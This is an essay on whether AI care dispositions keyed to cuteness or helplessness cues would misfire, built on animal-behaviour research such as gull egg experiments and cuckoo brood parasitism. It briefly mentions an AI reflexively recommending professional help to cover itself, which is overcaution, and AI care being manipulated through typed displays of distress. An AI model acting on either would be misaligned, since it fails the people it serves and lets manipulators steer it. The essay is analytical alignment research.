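# Do cuteness and helplessness cues make AI care generalize to the wrong targets?

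## What it means for care to reach the wrong target

Animals sometimes give parental care to creatures that are not their young. A 2010 video shows a cardinal dropping what look like seeds into the open mouths of goldfish in a pond. According to the caption, the bird came back as many as six times a day. In *Bird Filmed Feeding Goldfish* (Bittel, 2017), Princeton biologist Christina Riehl guesses that a goldfish's mouth at the surface is close enough in size and shape to a nestling's to trigger feeding.

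AI systems could make a similar mistake. Some researchers would like them to have a protective disposition toward people, modelled on the one parents have toward their young. *Recreating the caring drive*, an AI safety essay, argues for reproducing the caring drive of some animals. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested giving AI "maternal instincts", and *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* disputes that idea. If developers managed to train such a disposition into an AI system, would it care for people in particular, or for whatever looks helpless, including pets, simulated characters and other AI systems?

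The cardinal that fed goldfish illustrates the terms used here. *Care* means a disposition to act for another's welfare, whether or not the carer feels anything, so the definition fits a bird and could fit a machine. A *cue* is a perceptible sign that triggers care, here the gaping mouth. The *intended target* is the set of beings whose welfare the care is there to serve. For AI designers, that mostly means humans. For evolution, it mostly means the parent's own young, though "intended" is only shorthand in that case. The habit of feeding gaping mouths spread among birds because the mouths usually belonged to the feeder's own chicks. A *false positive* is care that goes to something outside the intended target, such as a goldfish. A *false negative* is a failure to care for something inside it, such as a hungry chick in the cardinal's own nest.

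One act can involve both errors. Riehl says that the cardinal is wasting its time, "especially" if it feeds goldfish instead of its own young. If the bird had recently lost its brood, it had no chicks to neglect and the mistake did little harm. The ornithologist Robert Mulvihill remembers books from the 1960s giving a lost brood as the explanation for a photograph of the same behaviour. These mistakes can also last. *Cardinal feeding goldfish redux* (Erickson, 2017) quotes an account of a cardinal in North Carolina that fed seven goldfish for days. The fish would gather when it landed on the pool fence and chirped.

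### Why care depends on cues

Parents cannot perceive kinship directly, so they rely on colours, calls, smells and knowing where their nest is. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, a study of siblings in blended families, states that an animal can favour its relatives only if it has some valid cue to who they are. Such cues include similar looks or smell, living in the same place, and having been together early in life. Each usually accompanies shared genes, but it can be present without them or absent despite them. Among the siblings in that study, living together influenced the relationship more than genetic relatedness did.

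Welfare is no easier to perceive, because hunger and pain are states inside another body and the carer has only a cry, a posture or a sentence to go on. In *Social drives 1*, the neuroscience and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) uses a spider to illustrate the difficulty. The genome can build a brain circuit that responds to a large spider in view, but not one that directly detects a spider the person merely has reason to believe is nearby, because no sensory signal corresponds to that fact. On his account, thinking of the hidden spider still triggers alarm because the thought overlaps with seeing one. He thinks sympathy for an absent friend works the same way. Presumably this kind of overlap also lets sympathy reach things that only resemble a person.

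Biologists have a formal account of the resulting errors. Suarez, Scharf and colleagues (2020), in *Signal detection, acceptance thresholds and the evolution of animal recognition systems*, trace it to a 1989 paper by H. K. Reeve. The animal has a template of an acceptable individual. It compares each creature that it meets with the template, accepts the creature if the difference *d* is below some threshold *t*, and otherwise rejects it. An "acceptance error" is then a false positive, and a "rejection error" is a false negative. A simple version of the cost of using threshold *t* is

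$$\text{cost}(t) = p \, c_{N} \, P(d > t \mid \text{target}) + (1-p) \, c_{P} \, P(d \le t \mid \text{not target})$$

where *p* is the share of encounters that are with real targets, *c*<sub>N</sub> is the cost of a false negative and *c*<sub>P</sub> is the cost of a false positive. Raising *t* shrinks the first term and swells the second. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (2026) shows this trade-off in simulated nests where half the eggs come from a brood parasite, a bird such as the cuckoo that leaves its young for another species to raise. The more tolerant the host, the fewer of its own eggs it threw out and the more foreign ones it kept.

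A well-adapted parent can therefore make many mistakes. If missing a hungry chick is far worse than wasting a meal, the best threshold is a loose one that regularly produces false positives. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better cue. In the same simulations, hosts with distinct egg types did better at middling thresholds than hosts whose eggs varied continuously.

A missing cue is only one source of false negatives. Byrnes lists several for human sympathy: the observer may not be paying attention, may not register the sufferer as a person, may see them as an enemy or as unimportant, or may wrongly believe they are doing fine. Some of these failures are motivated. A sympathetic observer finds another's suffering unpleasant and gets relief from looking away, so the disposition that produces care can also produce neglect.

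### Four cases

Suppose the intended target of care is human beings, and compare a simple disposition to care for anything that appears helpless, whatever its species, with one to care for any human, whether or not they appear helpless.

| Case | Example | Care keyed to helplessness | Care keyed to humans | Error made by care keyed to helplessness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpless human | a newborn, an unconscious patient | yes | yes | none |
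| Capable human | a healthy adult at work | no | yes | false negative |
| Non-human that looks helpless | a puppy, a crying doll, a chatbot that begs not to be switched off | yes | no | false positive |
| Non-human that does not look helpless | an adult crocodile, a cargo crane | no | no | none |

The two dispositions give the same result for the newborn and the crane but different results for the healthy adult and the puppy. In those last two cases, the disposition keyed to helplessness makes one error of each kind. It makes both errors because it responds to the wrong property.

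Adjusting the threshold does not help, because the puppy looks much more helpless than the healthy adult. Any threshold low enough to include the adult also includes the puppy.

Whether an AI cares about healthy adults matters at least as much as how it responds to puppies and pleading chatbots, which public discussion tends to focus on. Most people are capable most of the time, so a protective AI that stopped caring about them whenever they were coping would fail at the main thing its designers wanted it to do.

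Real systems probably respond to both humanity and apparent helplessness. As a rough model, suppose a system gives weight *a* to being human and weight *b* to looking helpless, and adds the two. The helpless human then receives *a* + *b*, the capable human *a*, the helpless-looking non-human *b*, and the crane nothing. The system would put an ordinary adult ahead of a whimpering puppy only if *a* is larger than *b*.

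### What training fixes and what it leaves open

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large collection of numbers that turns input text into output text. Training sets those numbers. Developers show the model an example, measure how far its output is from the one they want, and adjust every number slightly to bring the output closer. They repeat this many times, first on huge amounts of ordinary text, which gives the model broad knowledge, and then on narrower material that shapes how it behaves.

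In reinforcement learning, one of the methods for that later stage, developers supply a *reward function* instead of model answers. This is a rule that scores behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The rule shapes what the learner comes to want, but it is not the same as what the learner wants. Byrnes, who thinks the brain also learns from a reward function, illustrates this with a mouse eating cheese. Eating the cheese triggers reward signals in a hungry mouse's brain, but the cheese is not itself a reward. The mouse comes to want whatever it had in mind just before the signals arrived. Similarly, a rule that scores kindness to people in trouble does not fully determine what the learner will end up caring about.

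Training covers a limited set of situations, but a trained model will produce some behaviour in any situation. A learned disposition *generalizes* when it carries over to cases that were not in training, sometimes in ways nobody wanted. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude, gives an example. Suppose Claude learned always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even when this didn't help the person. Claude might also learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to, and that trait could affect its behaviour well beyond emotional conversations.

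In the rough model of the four cases, suppose that training contained only helpless humans, whom the system should protect, and cranes, which it should ignore. This training would fix the sum *a* + *b* but not how it divides between humanity and helplessness. A system with all its weight on humanity would score the same as one with all its weight on helplessness. The two would differ only when they met a capable adult or a puppy, and by then they might be in use. The division would depend on everything else about the learner, such as which property it picks up more easily and what it learned earlier. A developer who wants to pin down the division has to include capable adults and puppies in the training, or at least in the tests.

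Byrnes points to another difference between brains and current AI practice. People keep learning throughout life, and a desire that stops predicting reward fades. Developers commonly train a model and then release it with fixed weights, so a misdirected disposition remains until the next round of training. Continuous learning won't necessarily fix this either, because it adjusts desires toward whatever is rewarded, even if that isn't the intended target. If the cardinal finds it rewarding to feed any gaping mouth, it will keep feeding the goldfish.

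### Two senses of "wrong"

So far, a target has been wrong if the designers did not intend it, which we can check by asking them or reading what they wrote. A target can also be wrong because of the facts about who can be harmed. This second standard depends on which beings are *moral patients*, the philosophical term for beings whose interests matter in their own right. Byrnes uses it when he writes about the errors of sympathy. He gives indifference to the suffering of slaves as an example of a false negative and concern for the suffering of teddy bears as an example of a false positive. He also counts Google engineer Blake Lemoine's efforts on behalf of the company's chatbot LaMDA as a false positive. He takes no side on whether insects can feel, but says that if they feel nothing, campaigners for their welfare are wasting time and money.

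An animal can be the wrong target of care in one sense but not the other. Suppose developers want a model to serve only people, but it steers a farmer toward a more expensive system that is easier on the hens. Its care has reached a target the developers didn't intend, but if hens can suffer, they are a proper object of care. Tse, Moret, Ziesche and Singer, in *AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals* (2025), go further and find fault with the intention itself. They argue that proposals to make AI follow human intentions, preferences or values largely disregard most existing moral patients, and that developers should give AI systems at least a basic concern for animals wherever harm to them can be prevented without significant drawbacks.

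Others extend the argument to machines. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) holds that a non-negligible chance of being a moral patient is enough for some near-term AI systems to deserve moral consideration. If so, caring for a pleading chatbot is less obviously foolish than caring for a teddy bear, although the pleading may be poor evidence of moral status. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that AI should weigh human prosperity against the flourishing of animals and, eventually, digital minds.

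Not all developers intend AI to care only about humans. Askell and Carlsmith include "Welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" among the values that Claude has to weigh, alongside individual wellbeing and the protection of vulnerable groups. Concern for a hen is therefore not an error, even by the designer's standard. It might still be one if it regularly overrode a person's serious interests, so the amount of care matters as well as its object.

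Experiments on whom a model favours can show where its care goes and which cue that care follows, but they cannot settle the open question of which beings are moral patients. This report therefore uses *false positive* and *false negative* in their first sense, as errors relative to the intended target, except where a writer such as Byrnes uses the other standard.

### Cuteness, helplessness and distress

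"Looks helpless" in the table covers cuteness, helplessness and distress. Cuteness is about appearance, such as big eyes and round cheeks. Helplessness means being unable to feed, move or defend oneself. Distress is a signal of present need, such as a scream or a plea. People often confuse the three, probably because a crying human baby shows them all. But a plush toy is cute and needs nothing. A paralysed old man may be helpless without being cute or upset, and a strong climber who has just broken a leg is in distress without looking like an infant.

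People respond differently to at least two of the three. In *Tenderness and sympathy*, Lishner, Batson and Huss (2011) distinguished vulnerability from current need, which Lopez Perez, Carrera and colleagues (2017) describe as a visible shortfall in someone's wellbeing, such as pain or danger. In two experiments, people aroused tenderness only if they were vulnerable, whether or not they had a current need. Sympathy was high only when there was evidence of a current need. These findings concern feelings rather than acts of care, but they suggest that "the response to helplessness" may be more than one response, each with different cues.

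The goldfish fit none of the three descriptions. Carp and their relatives gulp at the surface to suck in insects and get more oxygen, according to Kevin Roche, a fish biologist whom Bittel also quotes. The fish were feeding themselves without help, but their mouths looked like those of nestlings begging for food, so the cardinal was responding to what this section calls a false signal of need.

This distinction matters when testing an AI system. If a model helps a whimpering puppy before a calm adult, the two differ in species, appearance, ability and distress, so testers can't tell which difference mattered. They need to compare cases that differ in only one way, such as a sleeping infant and a crying one, or a calm adult with and without a broken leg. The cues also depend on the system's inputs. A text-only model sees no faces, so its only cues of helplessness and distress are descriptions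 and claims, which anyone can type. Byrnes notes that a person who cares about someone's wellbeing can be manipulated by the emotions that person displays, real or acted. A model whose care followed expressions of distress would be open to the same manipulation by people and by other programs that write to it.

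## From the 1930s to the 1970s: simple signals found to set off care

In 1935 Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist, published a theory that could account for the cardinal and its goldfish. He proposed that birds' responses to one another are largely inborn, and that each response depends on only a few features of the other bird. Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch biologist, turned the idea into a programme of experiments. They helped found ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, and shared a Nobel Prize with Karl von Frisch in 1973.

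Some of Lorenz's best evidence came from mother birds. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, describes Lorenz's observations of a domestic hen. She runs to rescue a chick when she hears its distress call, even if a screen hides it. If the chick struggles in plain view under a glass dome that muffles the call, she does nothing. A duck may run to save a chick of another species because it sounds like her own ducklings, then kill it because its colour pattern is different from theirs.

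On Lorenz's and Tinbergen's account, the duck has one response to a sound and another to a pattern, and the sound and the pattern ordinarily come from the same duckling. It would therefore be misleading to say that she first takes the stranger for her own chick and then discovers her mistake. Tinbergen insisted that a detector belongs to a reaction and not to an object, so an animal can have one detector for rescuing and another for feeding without having a general detector for "my young".

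### Feature, detector, response

For the hen, the feature is the chick's distress call, which ethologists would describe as a sign stimulus. The detector is whatever in her nervous system picks out that call. Lorenz and Tinbergen named it the innate releasing mechanism. They never observed it directly, but inferred it from what animals did and didn't respond to. The response is running to the chick.

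Lorenz reserved the word *releaser* for a structure or movement that had evolved specifically to send such a signal. A chick's distress call is a releaser in this sense, but the roundness of an egg is not, even if it makes a gull sit on it. Later writers often use the word for any cue that sets off inborn behaviour, and that looser sense is enough here.

Experimenters find the feature by building dummies. The classic case is the male three-spined stickleback, a small fish that turns red underneath in spring and attacks other males that enter its territory. Tinbergen and his colleagues put models into more than 20 occupied territories. Some models were realistic but lacked red, and others were crude shapes with a red underside. The owners attacked the red ones much more intensely. A model with a red back was far less effective at provoking attacks, so the position of the red mattered as well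 as the color.

Features also add up. As Tinbergen described it, the animal responds when its internal motivation *m* and the contributions *s* of the features present together exceed a threshold *θ*:

$$m + s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n > \theta$$

This makes experiments easy to misread. Leiner lit a tank so that the male stickleback's red belly no longer showed, saw females mate anyway, and concluded that the colour had no function. But the male's courtship dance and the female's own readiness could have carried the total over the threshold without the colour. Tinbergen's remedy was to compare two models that differ in one feature, when other influences are weak enough for that feature to decide the outcome.

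The sum also explains some odd behaviour, because if *m* is high enough, almost any object can set off a response. A corn crake raised by the ornithologist Oskar Heinroth and his wife tried to mate with her hand. A cardinal that had just lost its brood might have had a similarly high *m* for feeding, although nobody measured it.

### Gulls and model eggs

Herring gulls nest on the ground and will roll a stray egg back into the nest, an act of parental care that researchers can count. According to Ruwet's *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)* (1999), Tinbergen's group in Leiden studied these gulls between 1935 and 1949. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, and R. H. Drent then led a group in Groningen that studied them for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974.

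The Leiden work suggested that gulls respond to an egg's shape and mostly ignore its colour. They accepted blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally well. Red was the exception, because gulls throw red objects out of the nest. When Tinbergen offered a red wooden egg of normal shape, the bird repeatedly began to sit down, then stopped to peck at the egg. If it managed to sit, it settled, because the feel of the egg now controlled its behaviour.

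Baerends's experiments were finer. He decorated about two hundred fake eggs, according to the University of Groningen, and took his students to a colony on the island of Terschelling to swap them for real ones. The university's account has the gulls caring about shape and size but hardly at all about colour or dots. That is too simple. In a 1984 review of the group's second monograph, *The Herring Gull and its Egg* (Baerends and Drent, 1982), the psychologist Juan Delius lists clear preferences for both:

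| Feature of the model egg | What the gulls did |
| --- | --- |
| Size, from half to twice the normal length | retrieved larger models more often, with a weaker tendency to favour normal size |
| Shape | retrieved cylinders and prisms less readily, but still retrieved and incubated them |
| Background colour | preferred green, then brown, yellow, blue and red |
| Speckling | preferred darker, smaller and more numerous speckles |

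When the researchers varied several of these features together, each seemed to add to the response. They could therefore combine the features to make an egg that gulls retrieved more often than their own. It was green, half as large again as a normal egg, and covered in dense dark speckles. Ethologists call an exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural one a *supernormal stimulus*.

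The comparison may understate the effect. Models painted to imitate real eggs did worse than real eggs, and Delius thought the monograph never adequately explained why. Presumably the models lacked something that gulls respond to, yet the gulls still preferred the exaggerated egg. But the group likened its testing procedure to playing chess with the gulls, and Delius complained that it left much to the experimenter's judgement and would be hard for others to repeat.

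Other birds respond as gulls do. Greylag geese will retrieve a gigantic egg. The standard examples in the older literature also include oystercatchers, which try to sit on an egg far too big for them, and ringed plovers, which prefer boldly spotted white eggs to their own duller ones.

### The chick that pecks at a red patch

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch on the lower half. The chick pecks at the patch, and the parent brings up food. The best-known gull experiments, which used model beaks, show what makes a chick beg but not what makes a parent feed it.

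In *Differential Effects of Chick Vocalizations and Bill-Pecking on Parental Behavior*, Miller and Conover blindfolded some ring-billed gull chicks, which stopped them pecking at the parent's bill, and surgically muted others. The parents of blindfolded chicks behaved normally. The parents of muted chicks still attended and protected them, but did not behave normally in every respect. So pecking may matter less to the parent than the chick's voice does. The red spot on an adult's bill can also affect its partner. *Families on the spot* (2009) reports that yellow-legged gulls doubled their feeding effort when researchers enlarged their partner's spot.

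The German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe had tested the chicks' response in 1937 with two stuffed gull heads, one with its natural bill and one with the red patch painted yellow. Two chicks taken from the nest shortly after hatching pecked 66 times at the natural bill and 26 times at the painted one. Two chicks from an incubator also favoured the red patch. Goethe saw chicks peck at cherries and red rubber soles as well.

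Tinbergen then made cardboard heads with yellow beaks and patches of different colours. In his original data, the chicks pecked more at the black patch than the red one, though textbooks commonly report that they preferred red. He later said that he had shown the red-patched model more often than any other, so the chicks might have lost interest in it. He adjusted the figures to correct for this and at first said so. A 2009 *Nature* news story, reposted by the photo journal *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, reports that his books of 1951 and 1953 no longer mentioned the correction. Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden who compared the successive versions, told *Nature* that many small steps had added up to a big one.

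Ten Cate had the original data sheets because Tinbergen left them behind when he moved to Oxford. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, recalls that he used to discuss the discrepancies in lectures, until some students suggested repeating the experiment with the original materials.

In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) did so with replicas of the models. In their first experiment they copied Tinbergen's uneven schedule, and red again failed to come first. In the second they showed every model equally often, which Tinbergen later said he had done but had not. This time red came first, and the other models stayed in the same order. The chicks' interest in the red model had indeed dropped disproportionately when they saw it too often.

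Tinbergen was therefore right about the gulls, although he misreported the evidence. The replication supports the claim that chicks prefer red, but not the stronger claim that they need red to peck. The Macmillan textbook chapter *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment* still calls the red dot "necessary", although Goethe's chicks had pecked dozens of times at a bill without one.

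In 1950 Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck found that chicks also respond to a supernormal stimulus, pecking faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near its tip than at a parent's bill.

### Why an exaggerated cue can beat the real thing

In the threshold account of recognition that Suarez and colleagues describe, an animal may accept a wrong object but never prefers it to a perfect match to its template. This account does not predict that a gull will prefer a giant egg. The gull must have a different kind of detector, one that responds more strongly as some feature increases, with no fixed ideal amount.

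Natural selection can easily produce such a detector. Let *x* be the size of an object near the nest, *p*(*x*) how often gulls meet objects of that size, *r*(*x*) how strongly a gull responds to them, and *c* the cost of that response in lost offspring or wasted effort. Selection favours detectors with a low total cost:

$$C = \sum_x p(x)\, c\big(x, r(x)\big)$$

Where gulls never meet an object of some size, *p*(*x*) is zero and the term vanishes, so selection doesn't favor any response to that size over another. The gull's response then depends on how its detector happens to work. If the detector's output rises with size within the natural range, it may keep rising beyond it. Gulls had never lost chicks by preferring an egg 50% larger than normal, because they had never met one before Baerends's experiments.

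For this to work, the response has to get stronger as the signal increases within its natural range. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* found some evidence of this. Natural differences in the size of the spot strongly influenced how intensely chicks begged. Delius noted that herring gull parents, unlike those of some other species, face little pressure to recognise their eggs precisely. That leaves plenty of room for preferences that don't match their own eggs.

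The rise need not continue forever. Baerends and Drent thought the largest models frightened the gulls, which would explain the weaker tendency to favour normal size. If so, the limit came from a separate fear response, and the egg detector itself may have had no upper limit within the range they tested.

Learning can produce a similar result within one animal's lifetime. In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a light of 550 nanometres but not for pecking at a slightly longer wavelength. In later tests they pecked most at about 540 nanometres, a colour that had never earned them food. Psychologists call this *peak shift*. In the usual explanation, reward creates a tendency to peck, strongest at the rewarded colour, and non-reward creates a tendency to hold back, strongest at the unrewarded one. Just past the rewarded colour, on the side away from the unrewarded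 one, the tendency to peck has barely weakened, while the tendency to hold back has weakened more. The pigeons therefore peck most there.

Peak shift requires a nearby example that the animal has learned to reject, while the detector argument requires only a gap in experience. In both cases, a wrong target can attract more care than the intended one.

### Lorenz on babies, animals and dolls

Lorenz extended the theory to human parents in a 1943 paper, *Die angeborenen Formen möglicher Erfahrung* ("The innate forms of possible experience"). He suggested that certain infant features set off affection and nurturing in adults, and called the combination the *Kindchenschema*, or baby schema. Glocker, Langleben and colleagues give his list in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking* as a large head, a high and protruding forehead, large eyes, chubby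 cheeks, a small nose and mouth, short thick limbs and a plump body. Other summaries add clumsy movement, which, unlike the other features, is a sign of limited ability and not just of a baby's shape.

Lorenz found the same configuration of features in the young of other mammals and birds, as Archer and Monton (2010) note in *Preferences for Infant Facial Features in Pet Dogs and Cats*. He also thought that people feel most affection for the animals that have it, and that dolls and cartoon characters had "evolved" to emphasise it, as East Carolina University's *Selection for Infantile Characteristics in Teddy Bears* recounts. In effect, he treated dolls as dummies in an experiment. If a doll with a few exaggerated features draws the same response as a baby, the response must depend on those features.

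But nobody had tested Lorenz's claim experimentally. He did not vary one feature while holding the others constant, as Tinbergen required for sticklebacks, or measure how strongly people responded. He also did not test whether the response was inborn in adults who had spent their lives around babies and dolls. Buying a doll does not show that the buyer is inclined to act for its welfare, since people can find a thing adorable without taking care of it. Researchers such as Glocker and colleagues measured the effects of the schema only much later.

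Lorenz had commitments that made an inborn response attractive to him before anyone had tested for one. That doesn't make the baby schema false, but it is another reason to want evidence. He had joined the Nazi party in 1938, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Nikolaas Tinbergen*, and he worked for its office of racial policy, according to Wikipedia's *Konrad Lorenz*. In 1940 he published on the damage that domestication supposedly does to inborn behaviour, and by 1943 he was warning of a similar decline in human beings. Those warnings assumed that people have inborn social responses that can decay.

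### How fixed, and how inborn

The egg experiments are still good evidence that a few features can direct parental care, and that a parent may prefer a fake to its own egg. The theory was weaker in treating the detector as inborn and largely fixed. Brigandt, in *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz*, describes the focus on innate behaviour as one of the commitments Lorenz made very early in his career that guided his later work.

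Tinbergen's own evidence included exceptions. A male cichlid fish reared alone would court a silvery ball, whereas males reared with other cichlids courted only live females. Experience had made courtship much more selective but had no such effect on fighting, which crude dummies could provoke however the males had been reared. Tinbergen admitted that his conclusions about inborn and learned responses rested on "relatively scanty evidence."

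Experience can narrow a parental response to the intended target, but it can also attach the response more firmly to a wrong one, depending on what the animal has in its nest while it learns. The Groningen gulls that had incubated peculiar model eggs, for example, later preferred to retrieve that kind, provided this didn't conflict with a stronger preference.

Even signals that seemed simple had inconsistent effects. Delius and Thompson, in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, found that the chicks' favourite colours changed with brightness, so "red" did not fully describe what they preferred. Another well-known case was a cardboard bird that frightened chicks when it moved like a short-necked hawk but not when it moved the other way, like a goose. *Hawk/goose effect* reports that when Moore and Mueller tested inexperienced chicks in 1982, the chicks' heart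 rates varied more in response to the hawk, but they showed no obvious fearful behaviour.

Lorenz (1965) noted in *Evolution and Modification of Behavior* that Tinbergen and many other ethologists had given up the word "innate". Baerends and Drent considered the innate releasing mechanism as an explanation for their results with gulls, but rejected it and proposed their own model. Delius thought this model improved on the earlier ideas but called it "somewhat plain".

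## How cuckoos exploit parental care, and how hosts defend themselves

Natural selection has favoured cuckoos and other brood parasites whose eggs and chicks drew enough care from their hosts. By contrast, the goldfish's mouths had not evolved to appeal to a cardinal, and people had painted the eggs that fooled the gulls. Brood parasites are the closest case in nature to an outsider adapting to a carer's cues.

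The zoologist Nicholas Davies (1999) describes in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* how the common cuckoo gets other birds to raise its young. The female visits a nest in the late afternoon, when the owners are more likely to be away. In under ten seconds, she removes one of their eggs, replaces it with one of her own and leaves. Her egg hatches first. A few hours later the cuckoo chick, still naked and blind, pushes everything else out of the nest. The hosts feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, even as it grows to six times their weight.

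Davies and Michael Brooke put model eggs into nests to test whether cuckoos and their hosts had adapted to each other. Most European hosts reject eggs that look unlike their own, and the cuckoos that specialise in those hosts lay eggs that match fairly well. Dunnocks don't reject unlike eggs, and the cuckoos that specialise in them lay speckled brown eggs among the dunnocks' plain blue ones. Birds that cuckoos cannot use, because they nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds, rarely reject odd eggs. This suggests that hosts evolved egg rejection in response to cuckoos, and that cuckoos evolved matching eggs to get past it.

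### One chick that sounds like a brood

A cuckoo chick gets all the food by killing its nestmates, but it also loses their begging, which would have made the parents bring more. The parents see only one open mouth instead of the four they would see in a brood of four. Yet reed warblers feed a lone cuckoo about as often as an average brood of their own.

Its size does not explain this. In experiments published in 1998, Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick as heavy as a cuckoo. The parents fed it less often than a cuckoo, and about as often as a single chick of their own. The cuckoo's advantage was its voice:

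| Begging in the nest | Calls per second |
| --- | --- |
| One reed warbler chick | 0.3 |
| One blackbird or thrush chick | about 1 |
| A brood of reed warblers | 3.6 |
| One cuckoo chick | 5.6 |

When the researchers played cuckoo calls through a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush chick, the warblers fed it as much as they would a cuckoo. Calls from a warbler brood had the same effect. Playing the calls of a single warbler chick beside natural broods made no difference, so the loudspeaker alone did not cause the extra feeding.

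The cuckoo calls faster than a whole brood, which is more than imitation would require. Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, explain why. Reed warbler parents set their feeding rate by combining what they see with what they hear, and the two signals together indicate the chicks' need more accurately than either does alone. The cuckoo's visual display is deficient, so it has to make up the difference with sound. Suppose, as a simplification, that the two signals add up like the features in Tinbergen's experiments:

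$$F = aV + bS$$

Here *F* is the feeding rate, *V* is the area of open mouth the parents see, *S* is the calling rate, and *a* and *b* are the weights parents give to *V* and *S*. A lone cuckoo chick shows less open mouth than a brood, so it has to call faster than the brood to be fed at the same rate. If it only matched the brood's calls, it would get too little food.

Kilner and her colleagues therefore concluded that the cuckoo succeeds by exploiting its hosts' existing responses, not by mimicking their brood. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) found further evidence for this by comparing the chicks of four host species with the cuckoos that specialise in them. The structure of the notes differed between the hosts but not between their cuckoos, so the cuckoos were not copying their particular hosts' notes.

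Warbler chicks could presumably get more food by calling faster too. But a chick in a brood of four would make the extra effort alone and share the extra food with three others, whereas the cuckoo has no nestmates to share with.

### A false mouth on the wing

The Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo chick also kills its nestmates, which leaves only one mouth to beg for food, but it compensates visually. It has a patch of bare yellow skin on each wing, very similar in colour to the inside of its mouth. Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging*, report that the chick displays a patch to its foster parents when they arrive with food, so that more than one nestling seems to be begging.

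To test this, the researchers painted the patches black. The chicks then got less food, according to Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*. The paint hid the false mouth without changing the real one, so the test was close to the one-feature comparison Tinbergen had recommended. Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda (2005) report in a companion paper, *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition*, that hosts mistake the patch for a mouth.

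The patches do not look much like mouths to people. But the host, a small songbird called the red-flanked bluetail, sees them in a rather dark nest while delivering food, so they only have to be convincing under those conditions.

### Is the cuckoo chick a supernormal stimulus?

The cuckoo chick is a popular example of a supernormal stimulus, like the big green egg that gulls preferred to their own. People used to cite the chick's mouth, which is much redder than the mouths of its hosts' own chicks. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, tested this by reddening the mouths of nestlings in the nests of robins, dunnocks and reed warblers. None of the three species gave the red-mouthed chicks more food.

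That result may be less reliable than it seems. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011), in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, objected that such experiments had not taken bird vision into account. Birds can see ultraviolet light, so a mouth that looks convincingly red to an experimenter may not look that way to a robin.

The amount of food hosts bring also counts against the label. Reed warblers can bring more food for a while when extra chicks are added to their nest, but they don't do so for a cuckoo. Davies suggests that cuckoos might gain nothing by making their hosts work at a pace they can't sustain.

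Tomáš Grim still describes the cuckoo chick as a supernormal stimulus. In *Experimental evidence for chick discrimination without recognition in a brood parasite host* (2006), he found that reed warblers that abandoned a nest left warbler chicks at about 12 days old and cuckoos at 14 or 15. The cuckoo's begging may have kept the parents at the nest longer. Grim also offers another explanation. A 50-gram cuckoo can survive longer without food than a warbler chick of under 10 grams, so the parents may have given up on both at a similar age and the cuckoo took longer to die.

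Great spotted cuckoos raised by magpies provide better evidence for an unusually strong signal. Adult birds often attack unrelated young that beg from them, yet *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults* reports that magpies other than the foster parents provided 43% of the observed feedings. Cuckoo fledglings also survived well when the researchers moved them far from the territories where they grew up.

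The signals do not work on every carer, though. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (Tian, Han et al., 2025) tested common cuckoo calls at the nests of barn swallows, an uncommon host in north-eastern China. Males fed their chicks less often than they did in silence or with recorded swallow calls, although the study had predicted more feeding. Females also fed less often when they heard cuckoos that reed warblers had raised. The silent hour always came first, and the cuckoo recordings were a few decibels quieter than the swallow ones, so the drop might be partly an artefact. Still, nothing suggests that the cuckoo calls made swallows feed more. The begging calls of the shiny cowbird, a South American brood parasite, seem to work on more species. In an earlier playback experiment that the paper cites, they increased feeding both in house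 wrens, which are hosts, and in great tits, which are not.

Much of the disagreement arises because the cuckoo can be compared with either a single host chick or a whole brood. A reed warbler brings far more food to a cuckoo than to a single chick of its own, so the cuckoo's call is supernormal compared with one chick's. Compared with a brood's, the call is still exaggerated, but it draws an ordinary amount of care.

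### When rejecting an egg is worth the risk

For a host inspecting its eggs, keeping a cuckoo egg is a false positive and throwing out one of its own is a false negative. Rejecting pays on average when

$$p \times B > (1-p) \times e \times C$$

Here *p* is the chance that the nest contains a cuckoo egg, whereas in the earlier cost formula it was the share of genuine targets. *B* is the average gain from rejecting when there is a parasite, *e* is the chance of wrongly rejecting one's own young when there isn't, and *C* is the loss from doing so.

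Suppose that rejecting saves two chicks on average in a parasitised nest, and that a bird inspecting a nest without a cuckoo egg makes a mistake a quarter of the time, losing one chick. If cuckoos lay in 10% of nests, the expected gain from rejecting is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 chicks and the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.225, so the bird should accept whatever it finds. If they lay in 20% of nests, the gain is 0.4 and the loss is 0.2, so it should reject. Rejecting is the better choice when cuckoos lay in more than about 11% of nests.

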